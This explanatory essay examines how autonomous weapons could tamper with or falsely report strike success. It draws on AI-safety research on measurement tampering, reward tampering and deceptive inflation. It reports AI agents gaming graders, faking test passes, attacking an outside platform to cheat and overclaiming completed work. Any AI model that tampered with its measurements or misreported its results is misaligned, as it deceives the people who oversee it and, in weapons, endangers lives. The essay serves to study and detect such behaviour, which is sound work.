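# Measurement tampering and false success reports by autonomous weapons

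## The problem of judging a weapon by its own reports

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets after launch with little or no further human control. If it carries the only sensors near the target, the people who launched it learn the result from the weapon itself. More generally, a system that people judge by measurements can do well by corrupting the measurements instead of doing the task, which AI researchers call measurement tampering. Nobody has publicly documented an autonomous weapon doing this, but AI agents that write software have done it repeatedly, which is the main reason to ask whether a weapon could.

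Suppose a small drone with a warhead searches an area for a missile launcher. When its software finds a match, it sends the operator a target-confirmation feed, the images and data that should establish before the strike that the target is the right one. The operator approves. The drone dives, the video ends, and the screen shows the status "destroyed". Similar weapons exist. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a Swedish drone that did this by relying on a map that a human had drawn.

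At that point the commander knows only that some video arrived, followed by a message. The video and the message agree, but they share a camera, a computer and a radio link, so their agreement adds little evidence. The word "destroyed" is also closer to a forecast than to an observation. The drone blew up, so either it sent the word before the explosion or software on the ground filled the word in when the link went dead.

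Suppose strikes like this one destroy the launcher 60% of the time, and the drone reports "destroyed" after 95% of its successes. If it also reports "destroyed" after 10% of its failures, the chance that the launcher is gone, given the report, is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or about 93%. If it does so after 90% of its failures, the chance is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.36), or about 61%, barely above the 60% expected before launch. The commander sees the same report in both cases and can't determine which case applies by collecting more reports, because measuring how often the drone reports "destroyed" after a failure requires identifying the failures some other way. That takes time, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing doubted people would have it.

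### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could run it, so an AI does. A learned model takes the view from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge predicted videos as good or bad, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

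A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but others are so complicated that the person can only look at the video. Some of the complicated ones produce a perfect video even though the diamond is gone. The Alignment Research Center's later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A thief can swap in a fake between two frames, so that the camera works properly but films the wrong object. Or someone can interfere with the camera so that it no longer records light from the diamond. The search compares only the videos, so it rates these sequences as highly as one in which the diamond never moved. It can do this without malice or even a concept of lying.

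Faking a success may also be easier than achieving it. One commenter on Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the vault paper, argued that controlling the observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world. Another comment made the stronger claim that as people set more ambitious tasks, the real goal gets harder while faking stays about equally difficult. This seems right and rather important for weapons, since a thicker roof makes a bunker harder to destroy but doesn't make a picture of it burning harder to fake.

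Christiano and colleagues support adding cameras but see limits to how much it helps. If a trick works on only one of two cameras, the pictures disagree and reveal it, but a second camera doesn't help if the agent can tamper with both. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that an AI could search for sensors and tamper with any it finds, and could use people's past actions to guess where they had put hidden ones. Human inspectors are sensors too, and in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their "report" itself.

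These are arguments about what a sufficiently capable system could do, and the Center offers no estimate of how likely any of it is. A drone with one camera and one radio cannot reach a satellite. Against that drone, one camera on somebody else's aircraft might settle the question, while ten more cameras on the drone itself might settle nothing. (The Center would prefer to train the model to disclose what it can already predict about the tampering, a hard problem in its own right.)

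*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as a system subverting several measurements of a desired outcome so that the outcome seems to have occurred when it has not. Its example is a coding model that is rewarded for passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) and forces the tests to pass instead of writing code that works. A strike may yield only one measurement, so for weapons the definition has to be a little wider. Here, measurement tampering means any action by the judged system that makes the measurements show success when the outcome did not occur. A measurement is any observation that people use to judge the outcome, such as a video frame, a sensor reading or a status message. The ground truth is what actually happened.

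### From the vault to the strike

| In the vault | In the strike |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the diamond is in the room | Whether the launcher still works |
| Cameras | Video from the seeker (the sensor in the nose that guides the dive) and telemetry (position, speed and fuze data that the drone transmits) |
| The AI that guards the diamond | The drone's own software |
| The person who judges the video | The operator and the commander |
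| A fake diamond | A decoy or an old wreck in place of the launcher |
| A doctored camera | Stale, edited or selectively transmitted frames |

The behavior in the last two rows takes less sophistication than it may seem to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. It fooled the human observer without hacking anything, by hovering between the ball and a fixed camera. A drone steers its own camera, so it has more ways to mislead an observer than the claw had. For example, it could approach a decoy from the one angle at which the decoy looks like a launcher.

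The comparison is imperfect, though, because a kill should be easier to fake than a diamond. The guard in the vault succeeds when nothing changes, so a faker has to maintain a steady, detailed image of the diamond for as long as anyone looks. A strike is meant to cause violent change, and the drone's video stops at about that moment. A flash, some smoke and a lost connection are nearly as consistent with a miss as with success.

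In the vault example, the owner can at least expect the guard and the thief to be at odds, but in a strike the weapon and the enemy can benefit from the same false report. An army whose launcher survived will often want the attacker to believe it was destroyed, because the attacker won't send a second drone after a launcher that its records list as destroyed. The army therefore has a reason to manipulate what the cameras record, and a weapon that earns credit for kills would be credited with one it didn't make.

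The explosion destroys the camera and the suspect software, and nobody can walk into the room the next morning to look at the pedestal. The destruction of the software does narrow the search a little, because it can't alter the data after the impact. A false signal was either already in the stream or came from a computer on the ground.

### Three causes of a false success report

A false success report is a report that a strike succeeded when it failed. For example, the screen might show "destroyed" when the targeted launcher is intact. Error, enemy deception or tampering by the weapon could each cause such a report, and a fix for one can be useless against another.

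Some false success reports are errors that nobody intended. The fuze may signal even though the warhead failed, or the ground software may record "destroyed" whenever a link goes dead. The error can also lie in the choice of target, in which case clear video of a direct hit does not show that the strike succeeded. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, includes a photograph of survivors of a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly forces. Ordinary engineering can reduce such errors by running trials, counting the mistakes, and replacing the fuze or rewriting the software rule. These errors do not depend on who is checking, so the error rate in realistic trials should be roughly the same in use.

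A weapon deceived by the enemy still works as its designers intended. Its camera accurately records what happened, such as a fire the enemy lit beside a real launcher or a direct hit on a plywood copy. To detect the deception, analysts need a sensor that picks up what the copy lacks, or a longer look at the site. They can also review the weapon's recordings again for signs of a decoy.

If a weapon's software tampers with its recordings, they are unreliable evidence of what happened. A sharper camera doesn't fix this if the same software still chooses which frames to transmit. A low rate of false reports in trials is also less reassuring than it would be for ordinary error, since the software may behave differently where nobody checks. The remedies are to collect evidence that the weapon cannot influence and to stop giving credit for unverified success. An investigator who mistakes tampering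 for error will tune the classifier and see the reports improve, but they would improve whether or not the tuning worked.

The line between error and tampering is not always sharp. A seeker that mistakes smoke for a kill has made an error. If the software points the camera at smoke because training rewarded "kills", the drone is tampering, whether or not it has anything like an intention. An outsider usually cannot tell the difference from a single case. The same limit applies to software agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks an agent's claim of success against a fresh grading of its work, and a contradiction shows that the claim was false, but not that the agent knew it was. The fresh grading matters because the original score might be wrong. Similarly, when a satellite image contradicts a drone's report, somebody has to check the image, since it might be wrong too.

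### Tampering and bad proxies

Tampering is also different from scoring well on a badly chosen measure. Roger and colleagues treat tampering as one kind of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but missing its point. Rogero gives the standard example of specification gaming, a boat in a video game that drives in circles collecting bonuses and never finishes the race. The boat's score was correct, but the designers had picked the wrong thing to count.

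A drone that earns points for landing within a metre of its aim point may reliably hit launchers in a spot where the warhead does little damage. Its readings are true, so the solution is to score something else. If the drone instead shifts its recorded aim point after a miss so that the miss counts as a hit, the reading is false, and choosing a better measure will not help until someone protects the record. A practical way to distinguish the two problems is to check whether the measurement is still accurate about the thing it measures.

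This test is harder to apply to substitutes. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to get a piece of software running when a component was missing. The tests passed, but only because the agent had made a replacement for the component. The test results were accurate in the same sense as the vault camera's footage of something shiny. The same problem arises when a drone dives on a vehicle that was already a wreck and reports the launcher "destroyed". The video accurately shows a wreck, but the commander uses it as evidence that the drone destroyed a launcher, which is false. These cases are therefore better classed as tampering.

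### What is known

There is no known public case of a weapon tampering with its own reports. The closest is a story that spread in 2023 about an Air Force drone that turned on humans, which Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, described as a "thought experiment". The lack of cases is little evidence either way, because tampering that works looks like success and outsiders rarely see strike records detailed enough to expose it. It is also quite possible that no tampering has happened, especially where a weapon's software never learned from scores on its own reports.

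The direct evidence comes from software. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes what OpenAI's model o3 did when asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the grader's timer relied on, so that the routine seemed to take almost no time. The program thus combined a fake diamond with a doctored camera. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Such behaviour appeared in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one particular task, so a single overall rate would mislead. In July 2026, as Rogero recounts, OpenAI models attacked an outside system, the model-sharing platform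 Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

False reports without any tampering are much easier to find. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible jobs reviewing files, with no pressure to lie. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. The researchers could establish this because they had a complete log of what each agent had read. A commander's only log of a drone's encounter with a launcher is the one the drone sends.

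The 80% figure applies to unfinished work on tedious tasks and is not a general rate of lying. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covered 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Incentives can make misrepresentation worse. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent under pressure to deliver left the code unchanged but reported that it had finished the job and that all tests had passed.

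Laboratory benchmarks and military history provide less direct evidence. Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for detecting tampering, but they made the false cases by hand and trained no AI to tamper. Their benchmarks can therefore be used to test detection methods, but not to measure how often tampering happens. People also have a long history of overstating what their military strikes achieved, which shows that false success reports can occur without AI.

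Applying findings about coding agents to weapons relies on an analogy, which is weakest when the weapon has no access to whatever judges its success. The agents that cheated were language models working on a computer that also held the grader or could reach it. A seeker that only sorts pixels into "launcher" and "not launcher" has nothing comparable to tamper with. But a drone that plans its own approach, chooses which frames to transmit and writes its own status message is much closer to o3.

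## How a target is confirmed and a strike is assessed

Militaries use the pictures and messages that a drone sends back both before and after a strike. Before the strike, the operator looks at the target-confirmation feed and approves or vetoes the attack. False data in this feed can get the wrong people killed. After the strike, analysts estimate the damage in a battle damage assessment (BDA), which commanders use to decide whether to attack again and which unit gets the credit. If the BDA wrongly lists a launcher as destroyed, the launcher can stay in the field with nobody looking for it.

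Confirming a target and assessing a strike both depend on what the target is, and the identification the operator approves usually stands. If the operator accepts an old wreck as a launcher, an analyst who later sees a burnt-out vehicle at the same spot may well record a destroyed launcher, and the mistake then looks like a success at every later step.

### What the operator sees

A small drone can't transmit everything its camera records. High-definition video amounts to about 1.5 gigabits a second before compression, while a small drone's radio may carry only a few megabits a second, so the drone has to leave some of it out. In the launcher example, the drone's software might search each frame for shapes that resemble a launcher, pick the frame with the best match, crop the picture around it, and add a box and a label such as "launcher, 93%". The operator judges only the cropped picture,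 and the other frames are destroyed with the drone.

Choosing the clearest frame to show the operator, as most designers would, favours false matches. Suppose a plywood decoy passes for a launcher in 2% of frames, and the drone films it in 200 frames while circling. If the frames were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure is lower, though a circling drone gets a variety of views. The operator sees one convincing picture and doesn't learn that the software rejected the same object in nearly all the others. This can happen without tampering, but a drone whose training had rewarded approvals could come to choose its frames in the same way, and the operator's screen would look identical. Sending the least convincing frame along with the best one would help and would use little bandwidth.

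Cropping can also hide civilians near the target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, warns that forces may fixate on a target and miss civilians passing through. It suggests software that monitors the area around the target and alerts the operator when someone appears, and software that detects when the scene no longer matches the earlier estimate of collateral damage. A tight crop removes the area that such software would monitor. If the alert software runs on the drone, the operator also has to trust that the absence of an alert means nobody is there.

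Some of what the operator sees may come from software that ran long before the drone took off. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional attack that uses types of AI it reports advanced militaries already have in use. Algorithms scan satellite images and flag a disused community centre because trucks keep coming and going. Software then intercepts a text from a phone that has entered the area and translates it as "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so the analyst has to accept the translation. Another program matches the phone to a man named Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just high enough for the system to classify him as a member of the opposing army.

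The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The evidence includes four social media posts, two figures for how many of the potential target's online contacts belong to the opposing army, six phone calls and three sightings near a base. That is 15 items, or 12 seconds each. The analyst runs out of time, skips the rest and confirms the score. A drone arrives with live video only after this confirmation. Software labels the objects in the video as large boxes or crates and the people, based on their size and gait, as males of military age. The analyst now sees men loading crates at a site that three or four other programs have already marked as hostile.

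The story is a composite, so it can't show how often any of this happens, but it does show why human approval can add less checking than it seems to. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that the algorithms form a chain in which each has its own flaws and feeds the next. If five programs run in sequence, and each needs correct input and is then right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right about 59% of the time, even though the operator sees a 90% label at the end.

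It can be hard to establish after a strike what software contributed to the choice of target. The US military acknowledged a civilian's death after airstrikes in which it may have used computer vision to look for threats. Airwars identified the civilian as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that US Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among 85 that an official had described. The command also reported no errors in the analysts' vetting. It may just have been unable to match one strike to a list. But if it kept no record of what the software had flagged, a review of the analysts' work would have missed any errors the software made before their vetting.

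### The assessor's procedure

The United States publishes the method its analysts follow after a strike in an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3162.02A, *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2021). A notice followed in September 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course still built around the instruction. Combat assessment has four parts. Battle damage assessment (BDA) estimates what happened to the target, munitions effectiveness assessment evaluates whether the weapon performed as expected, collateral damage assessment covers harm to anything else, and the re-attack recommendation advises whether to strike again.

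BDA itself has three phases:

- **Phase 1, physical damage.** Analysts look for visible signs such as holes, scorching and collapsed walls, and place the target on a scale that runs from no damage through light, moderate and severe damage to destroyed. The signs differ by type of target, so the school teaches bunkers, buildings, power stations, fuel depots, transport links, military equipment and ships separately.
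- **Phase 2, functional damage.** Analysts estimate how far the target can still do its job and how long repairs would take. A launcher with a few small holes may be useless if one of them goes through its fire-control electronics, whereas one with a burnt cab might still fire.
- **Phase 3, target system damage.** Analysts combine the individual results to estimate how much of a whole system, such as the enemy's missile force, still works.

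The weapon's own data can enter this procedure before the analyst requests any new images. To judge damage, an analyst needs to know what the target looked like before the strike. For a bridge, the attacker usually has old images. A drone that searches for its own target may find something nobody has photographed, and then the only "before" picture is the one the drone selected and sent. The analyst also needs a place and a time to request satellite or aircraft images, and both may come from the drone. If the drone reports destroying a launcher but gives the wrong field, the satellite will photograph an empty one. That image is poor evidence that the launcher was destroyed, but it doesn't contradict the report, because it shows no working launcher.

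The next entry point is the weapon hit assessment, a judgment of whether the weapon reached its aim point and went off. The striking force usually supplies it, while intelligence staff lead the BDA. This division is useful because the people who fired the weapon don't get the final word on what it achieved. Joint Targeting School also teaches weapon hit indicators separately from damage, in its lesson on munitions effectiveness. With a crewed aircraft, the striking force can draw on what the crew saw, the aircraft's video and the weapon's data. With a one-way drone, the unit that launched it may have only the drone's own transmissions. If so, the unit will pass these on as its hit assessment, and intelligence staff will receive the drone's judgment presented as the unit's.

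Assessments of functional damage and target system damage need little new data from the weapon, but errors in its earlier reports carry over into them. Section 1 gave the example of a drone whose "destroyed" reports were right about 61% of the time. If 20 such reports are counted as 20 destroyed launchers, the expected number actually destroyed is about 12. Disputes over such totals predate autonomous weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts disagreed about how many Iraqi tanks the air campaign had destroyed. Munitions effectiveness assessment also uses the weapon's data directly, because engineers want fuze signals and impact angles. A falsely reported hit makes the weapon seem more reliable than it is, and planners may then send fewer weapons at the next target.

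### What the confidence labels mean

An assessor also assigns a confidence level to the damage judgment. CONFIRMED means 95% or more, PROBABLE means 50 to 94%, and POSSIBLE means below 50%. These labels describe the assessor's certainty, not the severity of the damage, so "Light damage, CONFIRMED" means the assessor is at least 95% sure that the damage was light. A commander who reads only "CONFIRMED" will misunderstand the result.

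PROBABLE covers a wide range. The reports of the two drones compared in section 1 were right about 93% and 61% of the time, and both rates count as PROBABLE. A commander who receives only the label can't tell a fairly trustworthy weapon from one whose reports mean almost nothing. The report alone would justify CONFIRMED only if the drone reported "destroyed" after no more than 7.5% of its failures and somebody had measured that rate using evidence from other sources.

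One rule in the instruction is closely relevant to drones. If a weapon burst in the air and only a mission report supports the claimed result, the assessor should call the result POSSIBLE. A mission report is the striking unit's own account of what it did. An airburst may leave no crater or hole in a roof, so later images can be hard to read, and assessors are tempted to rely on the report instead.

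The rule for airbursts is stricter than the arithmetic would suggest. If 60% of strikes succeed, a mission report that carries no information leaves the chance of success at 60%, which would count as PROBABLE, but the rule puts it below 50%. One sensible reason is that a weapon's usual success rate shouldn't replace evidence about this particular strike. Otherwise, every weapon with a good record would be credited with strikes that nobody had checked. The same reasoning seems to apply to a one-way drone that leaves only a status message. It would be odd to trust that message more than a pilot's report because a machine wrote it.

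### The last frame

A one-way drone's camera is destroyed on impact, so it cannot record the strike's effect, even if the drone's software reports accurately. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second and its video takes a fifth of a second to encode and transmit, the last picture to reach the operator was taken about 10 metres before impact. That picture shows the target launcher intact, whether or not the warhead then explodes.

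So when the drone reports "destroyed", it is making a prediction with several parts. Suppose the drone hits its target 90% of the time, the warhead explodes in 95% of those hits, and an explosion there disables the launcher 70% of the time. Multiplying these gives about 60%, the success rate assumed in section 1. A perfect last frame can confirm only that the drone was going to hit, which raises the estimate to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. If the drone also sends a reliable signal that the warhead exploded, the estimate rises to 70%. No sensor on board survives to observe the launcher afterwards, so even with flawless data the estimate can go no higher and the result is only PROBABLE.

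By the same figures, an honest drone that reported "destroyed" whenever it hit and exploded would do so after every success and about 64% of its failures. The better drone of section 1, which did so after only 10% of its failures, would have to tell a disabled launcher from a scorched one after its own camera had been destroyed, which no change to the onboard software can achieve. An investigator who finds a very low rate of false reports from a one-way drone should therefore ask where its information about the aftermath comes from. The operators may be adding evidence from another source before they record the result, which would be fine, or the data may include only the failures that somebody happened to notice.

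The 70% figure is the weak part of this calculation, and it depends on the target. Against a thin-skinned truck, a large enough warhead might succeed 99 times in 100. A good last frame and a reliable fuze signal could then reasonably support CONFIRMED. But most of that confidence would come from earlier trials of the warhead, so the assessor would need to know that the object really was a truck of that kind, and that identification also came from the drone.

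### Links, companions and hit indicators

A two-way datalink lets the operator watch the dive and perhaps abort it. The video shows the approach and sometimes a late swerve, which is useful evidence of a miss, but it doesn't show the result. Losing the link is also weak evidence of a hit, since a hill, a jammer, a flat battery or an explosion can end the transmission. If the weapon was still several seconds above the ground when the video stopped, a hit is doubtful. The ground software needs to record the height at that moment, because a status of "link lost" doesn't include it.

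Onboard hit indicators detect the strike more directly. A fuze can signal that it has fired, and an accelerometer can record the sudden stop. The drone has only milliseconds to transmit either reading before the explosion destroys the radio, so many real hits will produce no signal, and counting these as misses would understate the number of hits. A signal that does arrive shows that the drone struck something and perhaps that the fuze worked, but hitting a tree beside the launcher can produce the same reading as hitting the launcher. The reading also usually passes through the drone's computer before it reaches the radio, so if the computer is suspect, the reading is too.

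A companion drone that stays overhead can film what the attacking drone can't, including the explosion, the fire and what the launcher's crew does next. This is probably the best option a small unit has. Drones that drop a bomb and fly on are likewise easier to assess than ones that dive, because their cameras survive the strike. Footage from after the strike also makes it possible to run a scheme like Ukraine's, which awards units points for strikes verified on video. But a companion's footage can be incomplete or misleading. Smoke may hide the launcher until the battery runs out. A fire may come from spilled fuel beside a vehicle that still works, or the enemy may have lit it, which US doctrine on denial and deception tells analysts to consider. If the companion takes its camera direction from the attacking drone, both may film the same wrong vehicle. If it runs the same recognition software,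 it may also repeat the error that led the attacking drone to that vehicle.

### How far software does the assessing

Reports from 2026 describe militaries using AI to assess strikes as well as to choose targets. Airwars lists post-strike assessment as the last of six stages in which militaries use AI. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* describes Project Maven, a US programme that began by sorting drone footage, as covering the process from target identification to battle damage assessment. Neither source establishes how accurate the assessments are or whether an analyst must approve them. Software that "assists" assessment might only display satellite images beside a target list, or it might mark targets as destroyed itself, in which case it could record a false kill without anyone checking.

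Official training material suggests that people still learn to assess strike damage by hand. The Joint Targeting School's August 2026 syllabus has about 15 hours of lectures and another 15 of practical exercises, in which students assess damage and brief the result. It has no lesson on AI or automated assessment, so an officer could finish the course without learning how to check a machine's assessment. The syllabus is only moderate evidence about practice, because commands often adopt software before schools teach it.

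The pressure to automate comes largely from speed. Al Jazeera cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that Maven cut work from hours or days to seconds in the war with Iran, and reports that the military used it to process thousands of strikes in minutes. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* quotes Craig Jones, an expert on targeting, who called the resulting pace "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". Assessment doesn't speed up as much, because smoke has to clear and a satellite has to pass overhead. Even if every image arrived at once, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 strikes would need about 167 hours. The drone's own report is available immediately, so a busy headquarters may start using it as a stopgap and eventually stop replacing it with an analyst's assessment.

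Automation could also remove an unplanned check that analysts now provide. An analyst looking at a picture of a supposed launcher may notice that it has no wheels. Assessment software that receives the label "launcher" from the drone, and then measures how much the picture changed after the strike, would find a large change and record severe damage to a launcher. Airwars warns that the anomaly detectors used on satellite images may have trouble distinguishing threats from ordinary variation in the scene. A detector that compares images before and after a strike would have much the same trouble with smoke, shadows and a vehicle that has driven away. The safest arrangement would be for the software to assess the pictures without seeing the drone's label or claim of success, and then compare its assessment with the drone's report. This takes little work to set up, but it makes the software look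 worse because it reveals disagreements that the label used to hide.

### Where a false value can enter

| Link in the chain | Who or what controls it | What a false value would cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of frames for the operator | The drone's software | The operator approves a decoy, a wreck or a civilian vehicle |
| Crop, box and label | The drone's software, sometimes with software on the ground | The operator misses people nearby or accepts the wrong identity |
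| Background intelligence on the target | Analysts and the software that feeds them | The operator reads an innocent scene as a hostile one |
| Approval or veto | The operator | The records show a human check that hardly took place |
| Reported position and time | The drone's navigation, which an enemy may jam or mislead | Satellites and aircraft photograph the wrong place |
| Final video and telemetry | The drone's software and its radio link | A miss goes down as a hit |
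| Fuze signal | The fuze and the drone's computer | A dud counts as an explosion, and engineers overrate the weapon |
| Status message | The drone's software or a rule in the ground software | A lost link turns into a "destroyed" launcher |
| Weapon hit assessment | The striking force | Intelligence staff start from a hit that never happened |
| Physical and functional damage | Intelligence staff, perhaps with assessment software | A working launcher leaves the target list, or a second weapon goes to a wreck |
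| Confidence label | The assessor | A commander treats a guess as settled |
| Target system total | Intelligence staff who combine the results | Commanders underestimate what the enemy can still fire |
| Re-attack recommendation | Operations and intelligence staff | The launcher survives to fire, or the force wastes a weapon |
| Credit for the strike | The command that keeps the score | Units and software developers learn that unverified success pays |

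## Working out whether a system has reason and means to misreport

A false value can enter a strike report at many points, mostly by accident. To judge whether the weapon's own software might be the source, an investigator can ask whether anything optimises the system on reported success and whether the system's actions can affect the report. Tampering requires both a reason and a means, so if the answer to either question is clearly no, the remaining explanations are error and enemy deception. If both answers are yes, tampering would be rewarded and is possible, but that is far from showing that it happened.

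A system can have a reason in this sense without wanting anything. Optimising means keeping whatever scores well and dropping whatever scores badly, and a procurement office can do that as effectively as a training algorithm.

The test adapts the theory of reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a kind of training in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to raise a number called the reward. By their definition, the agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They look for such goals by drawing causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. For the example drone, two paths lead from its actions to its score:

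```
drone's actions → state of the launcher  → video → report → score
drone's actions → how the camera sees it → video → report → score
```

Whoever sets the score wants the drone to use the upper path. Everitt and colleagues call the lower path tampering with the reward function's input. The scoring rule works as written, but the information it receives no longer matches the facts. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They treat interference with the scoring rule itself as a separate problem. The program that scores a drone usually runs in a laboratory or a headquarters, where the drone can rarely reach it, so the input is more likely to be the weak point.

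If no path in a diagram like this runs from the drone's actions through an item to the score, the drone has no instrumental goal to influence that item. A path shows only that such a goal is possible, because the influence may still be zero, for example if the ground software ignores the data in question. Ruling out a goal this way also requires a diagram that includes every arrow. A reviewer who forgets that the satellite gets its coordinates from the drone will wrongly conclude that the drone can't affect the satellite evidence.

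Everitt and colleagues also compare agents that act on the same observations the scoring rule uses with agents that have a separate source. If an agent steers by the same images that determine its reward, corrupting them also deprives it of the information it needs to steer. An agent with a separate source of images avoids this loss, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper. A drone that searches full frames on board and transmits only a crop is the second kind of agent, since it can corrupt the crop without losing anything it needs to fly.

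### Where optimisation can enter

Reinforcement learning in a simulator is the most obvious place to look for a reason to misreport. The simulator tracks whether the simulated launcher still works, so designers can reward actual destruction, and misreporting then earns nothing. Misreporting can earn reward when they compute the reward from simulated video, the drone's own status message or the opinions of people who watch the footage. They may have good reason to use video, because a reward based on it also works on real flights, where nobody has the ground truth.

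Roger and colleagues describe a sequence in which an AI first learns to imitate human demonstrations and is then trained for higher reward. People understand the AI's behaviour well enough to rule out tampering during the imitation stage, but may not afterwards. A vendor's assurance that its drone learned from expert pilots therefore helps rule out tampering only if training stopped after the imitation stage.

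A drone that explodes can't learn from its own strike, but later versions can. Suppose a developer trains them on strike records, as some already do with footage from Ukraine, and uses the drone's reports as labels. Each false report of "destroyed" then trains the next version to treat smoke or a broken link as a sign of success. That version reports more false successes, which become labels for the version after it. This can happen without any reward in training, because the developer trusts the labels.

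Buyers and vendors can create the same pressure even when the software is fixed code that doesn't learn. An army optimises on reports when it tries several vendors' drones, or two versions of one vendor's software, and keeps the one with the most reported kills. A vendor does the same when its engineers change the status recorded after a lost link from "unknown" to "destroyed" and see the acceptance score go up.

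Documents are often enough to establish whether a system has reason to misreport. An investigator can check the reward specification, the source of the training labels, the acceptance criteria in the contract, and any figures the program office uses to compare versions. If any of these counts strikes that only the weapon itself reported, the system has reason to misreport.

### Three versions of one drone

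Suppose an army compares three versions of the drone's software and gives a version one point for each strike that looks successful. Version A destroys the launcher 60% of the time and reports honestly. Version B also destroys it 60% of the time but makes half its failures look like successes. Version C destroys it 50% of the time and makes 80% of its failures look like successes.

| Version | True success | Failures disguised | Score per strike | Chance that a reported kill is real | Launchers destroyed out of 100, with one re-attack |
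| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 100% | 84 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.80 | 75% | 72 |
| C | 50% | 80% | 0.90 | 56% | 55 |

C is the worst weapon, but it wins the trial easily. After only 20 trial strikes each, C would report more kills than A about 98% of the time, so a longer trial would make the army more confident in C instead of correcting its mistake.

The last column shows the result if the army sends a second drone of the same version after every launcher it knows survived. With A, the army knows about all 40 survivors and destroys another 24. With C, it knows about only 10 of the 50 survivors and destroys another 5. A's lead over C grows from 10 launchers to 29. A uses more drones in total, 140 against 110, but fewer for each launcher destroyed.

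The score also barely rewards real improvement. If p is the true success rate and h is the share of failures that look like successes, the score is p + (1 − p)h. Raising p from 50% to 60% would raise C's score only from 0.90 to 0.92, but an honest drone's from 0.50 to 0.60. A team that tunes C by this score will therefore raise it little by improving guidance, and much more by disguising the failures that still look like failures. If the team retrains on C's records, 40 of every 90 strikes labeled "destroyed" will have left the launcher working.

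This can happen without anyone intending it. The three versions might differ only in how long the camera keeps transmitting, or in a default value that an engineer picked without much thought. The army ends up with the deceptive version because it ranks the versions by their reported scores. Distrusting all the reports equally doesn't help, since taking 20% off every score still leaves C first, at 0.72 against 0.48 for A.

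### Deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally define this pattern in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts at a task and an algorithm learns to produce the kind they prefer. The paper analyses what happens when people see only part of each attempt.

Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value a person would expect from the observations alone. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging over the attempts that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces gives the policy's true performance J, its apparent performance J_obs and its two average errors. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher.

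To apply this to the three drones, we can count a destroyed launcher as 1 and a surviving one as 0, and assume the evaluator believes every report. C's average overestimation error is then 0.40, compared with zero for A, and its apparent performance is 0.90, compared with 0.60 for A. So C shows deceptive inflation relative to A. B does too, although it shoots at least as accurately as A.

Lang and colleagues define a companion failure, overjustification, in which a policy reduces the underestimation error but performs worse. For example, a drone might fly past a launcher to hit a fuel truck because a burning truck is easier to confirm than a disabled launcher. Every report it sends could be true, so a check for false reports might not catch this behavior. That is a reason to examine what a weapon chooses to attack as well as what it reports.

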